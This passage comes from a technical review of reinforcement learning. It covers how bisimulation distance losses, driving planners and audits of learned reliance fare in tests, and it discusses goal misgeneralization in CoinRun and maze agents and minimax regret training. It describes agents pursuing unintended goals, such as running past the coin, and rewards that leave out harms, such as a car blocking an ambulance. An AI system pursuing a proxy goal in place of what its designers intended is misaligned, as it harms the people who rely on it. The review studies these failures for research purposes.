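where the impulse of a collision is the force multiplied by its duration, in newton-seconds. They designed it to compare encoders on a highway with 20 other vehicles, and it would be a poor guide where people walk. A car that hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 20 metres per second delivers an impulse of roughly 1,400, which costs 0.14. With steps of a twentieth of a second, the difference in progress between driving at 20 and at 17 metres per second is 0.15. By immediate reward, an encoder trained on this formula would have slightly more reason to separate two speeds on an empty road than to separate an empty road from one with a person on it.

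Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information in this way could lead the agent to make unsafe decisions in situations it has not met. As in other cases where an encoder wrongly merges situations, the encoder itself would need retraining with a reward that covers the harm.

### Asking people which behaviours are alike

People often know which differences matter before anyone has written a reward function. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this knowledge to train an encoder for a robot arm by showing people three paths the arm might take and asking which two were most alike. Two paths that look different may be alike in staying close to the table and far from a laptop, which matters if the arm is carrying coffee.

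If a person picks paths 1 and 2 over path 3, the loss is

max(0, d₁₂ − d₁₃ + α) + max(0, d₁₂ − d₂₃ + α)

where each d is the squared distance between two representations and α is a margin. As with DreamSim, training moves the chosen pair together until both paths are clearly closer to each other than to the third. Bobu and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a separate reward for each user, based on which of two paths that user prefers.

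In simulation, an artificial user judged similarity by four properties, such as the arm's distance from a person and whether it held the cup upright. The encoder trained on 1,000 of these answers represented the properties better than an autoencoder or encoders trained on preferences, and the rewards built on it predicted preferences better. With only 100 answers, it had no advantage on the more complex of the two simulated robots. Encoders trained on preferences often did worse than a network with random weights, perhaps because they had learned cues that only correlated with what the training users wanted.

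Ten people then gave 100 answers each about a version with two properties, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The representation trained on these answers predicted the two properties twice as well as a random network's did. It also helped predict the preferences of a person whose answers Bobu and colleagues had left out of training.

The effect on predicted preferences was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to choose when both properties changed at once, and some judged the same paths differently when they saw them from another viewpoint. The researchers had also told participants which two properties mattered, so the study does not show that people would reveal an unstated concern through such answers.

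The method avoids one weakness of judgments about single images. Someone who would match the printed wall with the open road in still pictures would see one car crash and the other continue in recordings of whole drives. But this requires a recording of such a crash, from a simulator or a real car, just as DBC needs one in its buffer.

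## Tests of consequence-based training in control and driving

Researchers have mostly tested DBC and its successors by giving simulated robots distracting backgrounds and comparing how much reward they earn. Early results looked strong, but later studies traced much of the gain to other parts of the networks. In driving, newer methods use knowledge about lanes and collisions more directly, though researchers have tested few of them in closed loop.

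### Early results with DBC

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots that learn to walk, run or spin an object. The robots appeared in front of a plain background, drifting coloured circles or natural video. The comparison methods included DeepMDP and SLAC, which trains its encoder partly by reconstructing images. SLAC generally earned the most reward on plain backgrounds. With circles, the other methods began to do worse but DBC did not, and on video DBC did substantially better than the rest. A DBC agent trained only with circles also coped with video.

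The second test took place on a highway in CARLA. A car with five roof cameras had 1,000 time steps, or 50 seconds, to drive as far as it could among 20 other vehicles. One baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method that gives the encoder no training signal of its own. DBC drove 179 metres on average, SAC 123 and DeepMDP 107. Over three training runs, DBC's final reward was 46.8 per cent higher than the next best method's.

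In 2022 Bertran and colleagues repeated the highway task with the same reward and traffic but changed the network slightly, so that the policy and value estimates shared one encoder that processed each recent camera frame separately before joining the results. Over five runs, SAC earned 168 ± 9 and DBC 160 ± 7. A version of DBC with entangled sampling, which removes the sampling error in its distances, earned 157 ± 11. Bertran and colleagues concluded that the original network suited the task poorly and that the distance loss had partly compensated. Longer training may also have helped SAC, since the 2022 agents trained for 500,000 steps and the original driving figures came after 100,000.

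The same team found a clearer benefit on simulated robots when both the camera and the background moved. They trained with two background videos and tested with 30 others. The baseline, DrQ, is SAC with random cropping of the training images. The table gives average rewards.

| Task | DrQ | DrQ with DBC | DrQ with corrected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 311 | 132 | 735 |
| Walk | 142 | 150 | 472 |
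| Spin an object | 293 | 144 | 487 |
| Swing up a pole | 229 | 207 | 270 |
| Run | 145 | 134 | 146 |
| Reach a target | 613 | 410 | 574 |

DBC's original loss lowered the reward in five of the six tasks. The corrected loss raised it greatly in three and made little difference in the others. Bertran and colleagues tuned the strength of each distance loss and reported the best setting. This gave both losses an advantage over plain DrQ, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a reward that more than tripled.

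### A comparison across 370 settings

Each new method had used its own network and extra training signals, so nobody could tell how much the distance loss contributed. Luo and colleagues compared five distance-based methods in one code base: DBC, MICo, SimSR, RAP (a later method that builds on MICo) and DBC-normed. DBC-normed adds Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's limit on the length of representations to DBC, but leaves out their two extra training signals. SAC and DeepMDP were the baselines.

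The study covered 370 combinations of task and noise. In 200 of them, the agent received the robot's exact state with random numbers appended. Another 30 used a fixed matrix to mix the state with the random numbers, so the agent first had to separate them. The remaining 140 used images with backgrounds of still pictures, video or random pixels. Of these, 56 tested the agent on backgrounds it had not seen in training.

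SimSR did best on most tasks with exact states, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. DBC consistently did worst. SAC and DeepMDP, which have no distance loss, were competitive throughout.

The results also weaken the early evidence from video backgrounds. Most earlier studies, including the original DBC study, used grey video. Luo and colleagues found that grey video was not much harder than a plain background, even for SAC, so an agent can do well on this test without any special method for ignoring backgrounds. Random pixels behind the robot, which look like a simpler distraction, were the hardest of the image settings.

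### Self-prediction and normalization

Much of the difference between methods came from two components that can be used without distances. Self-prediction trains the encoder to make its own next representation predictable, and layer normalization rescales the numbers in each representation to a standard average and spread. The table shows Luo and colleagues' results averaged over six tasks of varying difficulty, where the maximum reward is 1,000.

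| Method | Distance loss | Self-prediction | Reward without layer normalization | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | no | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

SimSR gains nothing from layer normalization because it already scales every representation to length 1. Once DeepMDP also had normalization, it matched SimSR without a distance loss. When Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR, its performance fell sharply.

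The comparison with DeepMDP is the strongest evidence against DBC. In this study, both methods trained the encoder to predict rewards and its own next representation, but DBC also used its distance loss. With normalization, DeepMDP scored 790 and DBC scored 312, so the distance loss seems to have hurt performance. This is consistent with the faults in DBC's sampling, which can place equivalent situations far apart. The result therefore counts against DBC's estimate of the distance more than against bisimulation metrics in general. Luo and colleagues did not test entangled sampling, the correction that had worked for Bertran and colleagues.

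### The denoising factor

Reward is an indirect measure of whether an encoder ignores noise, because an agent can fail for many other reasons. Luo and colleagues therefore introduced the denoising factor, which compares two average distances:

DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the representations of two observations that show the same task state with different noise. For a walking robot, the two observations show the same pose in front of different backgrounds. N is the average distance between the representations of two observations drawn at random from the agent's experience.

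| Encoder | P | N | DF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the background | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Responds to the pose and somewhat to the background | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Responds only to the background | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The result depends on the agent's behaviour as well as its encoder, since a fallen, motionless robot produces different observations from a running one. To compare the distance losses fairly, Luo and colleagues trained every method on data from the same kind of agent, in what they call an isolated setting. A SAC agent with its own encoder acted and collected the data. A second encoder, which had no influence on the agent, learned from the same data using only the distance loss. That loss used the recorded rewards, but the second encoder was not also trained to maximize reward, predict reward or predict its own next representation.

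Encoders trained with a distance loss filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained by self-prediction alone. Layer normalization substantially improved the self-prediction encoders but helped the distance-based ones only modestly. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally did not raise the denoising factor. Luo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the distance loss on its own is marginal.

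MICo scored low in this test, as its definition suggests. It can assign a state a positive distance from itself, so it does not reduce P all the way to zero.

The isolated tests used six tasks, with the same kind of noise in training and testing. They don't show whether a better estimate of the distance would help when the noise is harder to separate from the task, as it was with the moving cameras.

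### Backgrounds the agent has not seen

All seven methods performed poorly when they were trained with a still picture behind the robot and then tested with different pictures. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in a fixed background. A distance loss cannot easily fix this, because it compares pairs of recorded observations. If every observation has the same background, no pair shows that two backgrounds can have the same consequences, and the loss does not determine where the encoder will place an observation with a new background.

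Video gives the agent more variety, and the methods transferred better to new videos. Reward dropped much more on unseen colour videos than on unseen grey ones. SAC lost little reward on the grey videos, which led Luo and colleagues to question whether agents need a distance loss for the usual test. SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive on unseen backgrounds of every kind.

### A revised metric

One reply to such results is that the methods used the wrong distance. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) changes two parts of that distance, including how it compares rewards. The usual distance for one policy compares average rewards, so it gives no difference in immediate reward between a state that always earns ½ and one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The revised version draws an action for each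 state separately and averages the absolute difference between the two rewards, which gives ½ in this example.

This makes the distance more sensitive, but it also builds in the effect that Bertran and colleagues had treated as an error. In the earlier example of a policy that drives on or stops with equal probability, the new definition puts the open sunny road at a distance of 5 from itself.

The second change is that the revised method learns the weight on future differences during training, whereas earlier methods fixed it in advance. Training sets the weight to whatever value brings the target closest to the encoder's current distances. This may make learning smoother, but the procedure does not tie the weight to how much the future matters in the task.

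The researchers added the original and revised losses to DrQ-v2, a successor of DrQ, and trained agents on nine robot tasks. These are the averages over the nine tasks.

| Method | Average reward | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 401 | 6 |
| DrQ-v2 with MICo | 298 | 3 |
| DrQ-v2 with SimSR | 311 | 3 |
| DrQ-v2 with revised MICo | 527 | 3 |
| DrQ-v2 with revised SimSR | 513 | 3 |
| TACO | 560 | 6 |

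The revision raised the reward of both methods in every task. Removing either change usually lowered the reward in the three tasks where the researchers tested this. The revised losses also outperformed the originals on three robot-arm tasks. The two original losses made DrQ-v2 worse on average, in line with Luo and colleagues' findings.

TACO has the highest average, although both revised methods beat it on some tasks. It trains the encoder to keep information that links the current state and a sequence of actions to later states, so it learns about consequences through prediction, without matching a distance. The scores for TACO and DrQ-v2 come from an earlier paper, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

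All of these tests used the standard backgrounds in both training and testing. They show that the revised distance can help an agent learn a task faster and better, but not that it helps the agent ignore distractions, which was the original reason for using such distances.

### Supervision from lanes and predicted collisions

Some recent work on driving gets information about consequences from the car's own perception system. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, start from a problem with imitation. A network that copies an expert's path also copies small deviations caused by driving style or imprecise steering, and may connect them with whatever else was in the scene. Their method changes the training target in three ways:

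- **Choice of lane.** The network scores the current lane and its neighbours and learns to pick the one in which the expert's path ended.
- **Path within the lane.** Where the expert drove close to the centre of that lane, the centreline replaces the expert's path as the target. Elsewhere the network still copies the expert.
- **Collisions.** The network learns to avoid paths that overlap with the predicted future positions of other road users.

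Only the last of these targets consequences directly, and it uses predicted collisions rather than real ones. The second removes some noise from the expert's behaviour by applying a rule about where cars should drive. The first still relies on the expert to show when a lane change is right, so a network could learn to change lanes in response to a cone, as PlanT 2.0 did, without detecting whether anything blocks its lane.

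The collision signal also has gaps. It covers only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, so it would not register hay bales across the road. It also depends on what the perception system detects. If that system detected lane markings in a picture of a road on a wall, the centreline would run into the wall.

Huang and colleagues tested the method closed-loop on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator. It reached a driving score of 78.08 out of 100 but completed only 48.64 per cent of routes successfully. They report that it beat an imitation-only version of the same network by a large margin, and that it also beat earlier systems with more complex designs. The comparison with the imitation-only version is the stronger evidence because only the training method differs. HiP-AD and SimLingo solved 71 and 79 per cent of the familiar routes in *Fail2Drive*, but the two benchmarks use different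 routes, so we cannot rank the systems from these figures.

### Auditing a planner that is already trained

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, look for misplaced reliance in a finished planner without retraining it. Their program removes one detected object at a time and measures how much the planned path changes. It scales this influence, I, so that the most influential object in the scene scores 1. A second score, ρ, estimates from physics whether the object could affect the car at all:

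ρ = detection confidence × max(overlap with the car's path, urgency of a collision) × weight for the type of object

The program then computes

suspicion = I · (1 − ρ)

and flags objects that score above 0.5. A further term, which raises the score when an object's influence varies between conditions such as rain and night, is left out here. Objects with ρ of 0.6 or more are never flagged.

Guo and colleagues tested this on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner they had built to brake for roadside mailboxes. On average, the mailboxes had an influence of 0.84 and a physical score of 0.06, which gives a suspicion of 0.79. Vehicles in or entering the car's path had nearly as much influence, 0.76, but their physical score of 0.78 kept their suspicion low. The program flagged 89 per cent of the objects the planner wrongly relied on, and 95 per cent of its flags were correct. Flagging by influence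 alone found slightly more of these objects, but only 34 per cent of those flags were correct.

They then audited SparseDrive, a planner trained on real driving, on 81 frames from recorded drives. Relevant objects influenced its plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as irrelevant ones. In a typical frame, however, the most influential irrelevant object changed the plan as much as an average relevant object. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because there were about 40 irrelevant objects per frame, and the largest of 40 measurements will be well above their average even if the differences are mostly noise.

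The physical score is meant to measure consequences, specifically whether an object could collide with the car or block its path. But the audit looks only for cases where the planner reacts to something harmless. It misses dangerous obstacles that the planner ignores, because they have little influence on the planner. Engineers could find these obstacles by also looking for objects with a high physical score and low influence.

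### Changing the plan at test time

CADET can also remove the flagged objects from the planner's input and compute a new path while the car drives. In the artificial scene where this made the most difference, the planner braked for harmless objects and covered 23.0 metres. With those objects removed, it covered 35.9 metres on a clear road.

On the recorded drives, removing objects increased the average distance between SparseDrive's path and the human driver's from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the measured collision rate rose from 0 to 0.08 per cent. Guo and colleagues take the small changes as evidence that distance from a recorded path is a poor guide to what a planner relies on. That criticism is reasonable, but it leaves them without evidence that removal made the driving safer. Their own measure of stability improved from 0.887 to 0.896. On real frames, they choose the test objects for this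 measure with the same physical score that they use to decide which objects to remove, so they treat the gain as an upper limit. They leave closed-loop tests to future work.

Such tests would matter because the formula can remove a real obstacle. Suppose something unfamiliar lies directly in the car's path and the detector reports it with a confidence of only 0.3. With full overlap and an ordinary weight of 1, ρ is 0.3. If the planner reacts strongly to the obstacle, so that I is 1, the suspicion is 0.7 and the program deletes the obstacle. The correction would then make the planner drive on, although its original reaction was correct.

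Other methods adapt the planner more generally. Guo and colleagues describe TOAD, which searches for a better path around the planner's first proposal, and Centaur, which continues to train the planner during use. Both are designed to improve driving overall, not to identify which objects the planner relies on. A higher driving score from either would not show whether the planner had stopped using a misleading cue or had produced a better path while still using it.

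### Ignoring backgrounds and avoiding dangerous errors

The tests with distracting backgrounds mainly detect wrong splitting, in which an agent treats the same situation as different because its appearance has changed. The printed wall exposes wrong merging, and success with distracting backgrounds is weak evidence that an agent avoids it.

An encoder can get the highest possible denoising factor even if it gives the printed wall and the open road the same representation. If it ignores weather perfectly, P is zero, and if it separates some other situations, N is above zero, so the formula gives (N − 0) / (N + 0) = 1. Reward is a better check, because an agent that merges situations important to its task will usually earn less. But a rare situation has little effect on average reward, and few errors in the robot tasks would be considered dangerous.

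The original highway study of DBC did measure crashes. The last row divides Zhang and colleagues' crash figures by the average distance driven.

| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance (metres) | 123 | 107 | 179 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Crash intensity per metre | 37 | 18 | 15 |

DBC drove the furthest, but DeepMDP had the lowest crash intensity. Per metre driven, DBC's crash intensity was slightly lower than DeepMDP's, so their ranking on crashes depends on whether the measure is adjusted for distance. If crash intensity is in the units that the reward uses for collisions, DBC's harder crashes lowered its reward by only about 0.07 points relative to DeepMDP, while its extra distance added about 72. Crashes reduced these agents' reward mainly by stopping the car, which then earned nothing more. The 2022 rerun reported only total reward, so it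 does not show whether SAC also matched DBC on crashes.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same network, one with a distance loss and one without, on drives that include a few crashes into walls printed with pictures of roads. Researchers would then test both copies on new walls with new pictures, each paired with a real road that looks the same, and count the crashes and needless stops. If the distance loss helps the encoder learn from those few crashes, the copy trained with it should hit fewer of the new walls without stopping more often on the real roads.

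## Goals and harms that training cannot tell apart

The proposed test with printed walls requires a few crashes in the training drives. Without them, an agent that keeps driving whenever the road looks open earns the same reward as one that keeps driving only when the road is open, so no loss computed from those drives can favour one over the other. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in simple games, where they can move the reward and see what the agent heads for.

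### Goal misgeneralization and loss of competence

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further training would get it to perform well. This second definition describes only behaviour, so it does not require the network to contain anything like a goal.

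One of their examples shows how this differs from losing competence. An agent in a simulated world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. During training, a partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before and followed the partner. Each mistake reduced its reward, and the agent could observe this in its input. An agent that stood still would usually have scored 0 or 1, but this one scored far below zero.

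### CoinRun

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the original game, the coin was always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

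Trained agents often collected the coin even after it was moved, because it lay in their path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a trained agent through 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of them. A program that moved randomly and jumped to the right did so in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent's skill in avoiding monsters could explain the difference. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues found that making the coin invisible hardly changed an agent's reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had slightly more influence, since their agents missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

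Langosco and colleagues also examined the part of the network that estimates value. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The estimated value peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right while the value estimates favoured the wall, and neither matched the goal that earned the reward.

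More variety in training largely solved the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed it far less often. Shah and colleagues varied its position within the last fifth of every level, and their agents then found it wherever it was placed. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese in one corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region that could contain the cheese, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

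### Colour and shape in mazes

The two cues in CoinRun were an object and a place. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues tested two properties of an object, its colour and its shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its path to the gem.

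Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They traced much of the preference to the way computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either one. On a black background, such an agent would see the following:

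| Grid the agent uses | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | sees both | sees only the gem |
| Green | sees only the gem | sees both |

An agent that sees only the gem will go to it whatever its shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of their agents chose the line. The agents were trained identically except for the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Seeing only the gem is an incomplete explanation, though, because an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

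Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually outweighed colour. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, using every combination of three colours and four shapes, and then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object. This gave 108 agents, and further training runs with distractor objects brought the total to 298. They tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects.

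The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. After the second stage of training, agents still favoured the colour and shape of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither.

Several differences between the studies could explain why colour mattered more in one and shape in the other. Langosco and colleagues shrank each image before giving it to the agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this erased the line about half the time but the gem only a fifth of the time. That can't be the main reason, because most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line after Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the problem.

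The choice of colours is a more likely explanation. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each use a single grid, whereas yellow uses two. Their mazes also contained visible black objects, so the floor cannot have been black. If it was light, red and blue objects would both appear as dark shapes in the green grid, and an agent using that grid could tell them apart only by shape. Another possible explanation is that the two groups used different networks. Training Brown and Young's network on yellow goals would help to distinguish between these explanations.

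### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. The predicted chance that the agent will go to an object when it is the only one present is

eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Training on a goal raises the values of its features until v reaches a fixed target, with easily learned features gaining more. If training on one feature does not affect the others, feature i gains

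kᵢ / (sum of k over the goal's features) · (target − present value of the goal)

where k is how easily the network learns a feature. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at zero, and shapes have four times the k of colours.

| Training | Cross | Ring | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

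After both stages, the agent values a red cross at 1.16 and a red ring at 1.00, so it would still prefer the cross even though its latest training rewarded only the ring. The ring shape also gained less value than it would have without the first stage, because red already supplied part of the target value. This resembles gradient starvation in image classifiers.

The full model, which also lets training on one feature change the value of another, uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version without the first stage did worse, but one that included both stages without their order did nearly as well as the full model, so order seems to matter less than the example suggests. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Given Ramanauskas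 and Şimşek's results, retraining with another seed might change an individual agent's preferences but would be less likely to change the overall pattern.

### Why a consequence distance cannot choose between two goals

There is a four-step argument that consequence distances, although they ignore appearance, cannot help when two goals earn identical rewards in training.

1. The designers intend one goal, but a second goal would earn the same reward at every step of every training situation.
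2. The distance loss uses only the training record, which consists of observations, actions, rewards and next observations.
3. The record would therefore be the same, number for number, if the designers had intended the second goal.
4. Given the same record and the same random seed, the method produces the same encoder.

Training therefore cannot give the encoder any information about which goal the designers intended. If the encoder happens to suit that goal, the cause must be something else, such as the network's design, earlier training or chance.

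The second step holds for DBC and similar methods. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the metric is defined in terms of a single reward function. Replacing recorded rewards with predicted ones, as in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, does not avoid the problem, because the predictor is trained on the same record.

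CoinRun meets the first condition. On the training levels, Armstrong and colleagues note, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end are identical. Consider three positions in which the agent is about to step right:

- **End with coin.** The next step reaches both the coin and the end of the level.
- **Coin only.** The next step reaches a coin in the middle of the level.
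- **End only.** The next step reaches the end of a level that has no coin.

Suppose that no reward follows this step in any of the three, and that future differences have the same weight as in the earlier road example. The distances are then as follows:

| Pair | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end |
|---|---|---|
| End with coin, coin only | 0 | 0.1 |
| End with coin, end only | 0.1 | 0 |
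| Coin only, end only | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two goals require different representations, but only "end with coin" occurs in training. No recorded pair includes either of the other positions, so the loss does not determine where the encoder places them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result under a weaker condition. The two goals need only have the same best policies throughout training, and can assign different rewards. In that case, a training method that could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

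Under this weaker condition, a consequence distance could sometimes help. In a game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around and learned to collect shields. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. But apples had earned reward during training and shields never had, so a distance loss would have had a difference to train on, unlike in CoinRun.

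A metric that covered unseen levels could also separate the goals. Designers with a simulator could place the coin in the middle of a level, reward the agent for taking it, and compute the distances in the middle column of the table. But if they had such levels and a correct reward in them, they could also train the agent on a few of them directly, and in CoinRun 2 per cent was enough for a large improvement. The distance loss would be worth adding only if it made learning from those few levels faster or more reliable.

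Armstrong and colleagues show that one human answer may supply the information missing from training. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, collected images, without any rewards, from 50 levels with moved coins. It used them to form two hypotheses about what the reward was for, which corresponded to the coin and to the end of the level. A person then chose between two images, one for each hypothesis. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, compared with 65.4 per cent for an agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses without the human choice.

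### Harms that the reward leaves out

A consequence distance can also fail when training covers every relevant situation but the reward omits a harm. The agent can then score perfectly and still do damage, unlike in goal misgeneralization, where it scores badly on a correct reward.

Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps driving and 0 when it pulls over. In one scene an ambulance with its siren on is stuck behind the car, and in the other an ordinary van is behind it. If the car pulls over, the ambulance passes and the road is then the same as in the second scene. The designers penalized collisions but forgot to penalize blocking an ambulance, so the car isn't penalized if the ambulance waits behind it without a collision.

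| | Ambulance behind | Van behind |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for driving on | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for pulling over | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for driving on, with a penalty of 1 for blocking an ambulance | 0 | 1 |

Under the original reward, both actions earn the same in both scenes, now and later, so the distance between the scenes is zero. An encoder that matched the metric perfectly would merge them, leaving the car unable to pull over only for the ambulance. With the penalty, driving on reveals a difference of 1 at every step, and the distance becomes

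d = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · d, which gives d = 1

Training on more drives with ambulances would not help, because each drive would add another pair of scenes with equal rewards, and the loss trains the encoder to merge such pairs. An encoder trained to reconstruct images might keep information about the ambulance because it covers many pixels. In this case, a representation based on appearance would be safer than one that perfectly matches the measured consequences.

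Such omissions are not always oversights. Friedl and colleagues point out that developers cannot base training feedback directly on things they do not observe. The car's sensors record the ambulance but not whether its patient reached the hospital in time, so developers have to decide in advance that blocking an ambulance is bad and penalize the blocking instead.

### Training on the levels with the highest regret

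The main alternative to changing the encoder's loss is to change which situations the agent trains on. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that searches for situations where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. This shortfall is called regret. For a policy π in a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = best possible value in θ − value of π in θ

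The next table shows the regret of an agent that always runs to the end of a CoinRun level, if the coin is worth 1.

| Level | Best possible | Agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin on a ledge off the agent's path | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains why regret is a useful measure. Regret is low both when a level is too easy and when it is impossible, so it is highest on levels that are hard but solvable. A search for low rewards alone might select the level with the sealed coin, from which the agent can learn nothing.

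Minimax regret training works as a game between two programs. One picks the levels with the highest regret, and the other trains the agent to reduce it:

min over π, max over θ of regret(π, θ)

If the agent ignores coins on ledges, the first program keeps choosing ledges until the agent goes for the coin. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that the agent can solve every solvable level at equilibrium, when neither program can do better by changing its strategy alone, provided the rewards meet certain conditions.

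### The theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, which optimizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal there can miss the best possible return by more than some amount C. Returns lie between 0 and 1, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β is their share in use. Training in practice doesn't reach the best score, so they considered any policy within ε of it.

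Their first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, ordinary training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal and falls short by more than β · C in use. For example, if 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing and ε is 0.02, an agent that fails completely on those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within the tolerance. If C is 0.5 and 90 per cent of levels in use are distinguishing, the same agent loses more than 0.45.

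Under the second theorem, a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the minimax value gets within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels from the same set. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in all of them, and the minimax value is zero. A policy within ε of that value has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mix of them.

The guarantee is much stronger than anything ordinary training offers, but its condition is also harder to meet. This method has to get within ε even in the worst level, however rare, while ordinary training only has to do so on average. The theorem does not establish whether a real training program can achieve this.

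### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese usually lay in the top left corner. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, and distinguishing levels put the cheese and the dish in different places. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Most of the training levels for this maze had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

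Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until enough levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. This took about 10 per cent of levels in the corner and key mazes and about 1 per cent in the dish maze, so the 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

The researchers then tested two regret-based methods. One, a form of prioritized level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the corner maze, both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did so in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but only when it could compute the best possible return exactly.

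The methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the program to find. Level replay can repeat a level only after it has turned up by chance. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL also had to find one first. When the researchers allowed edits that could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix.

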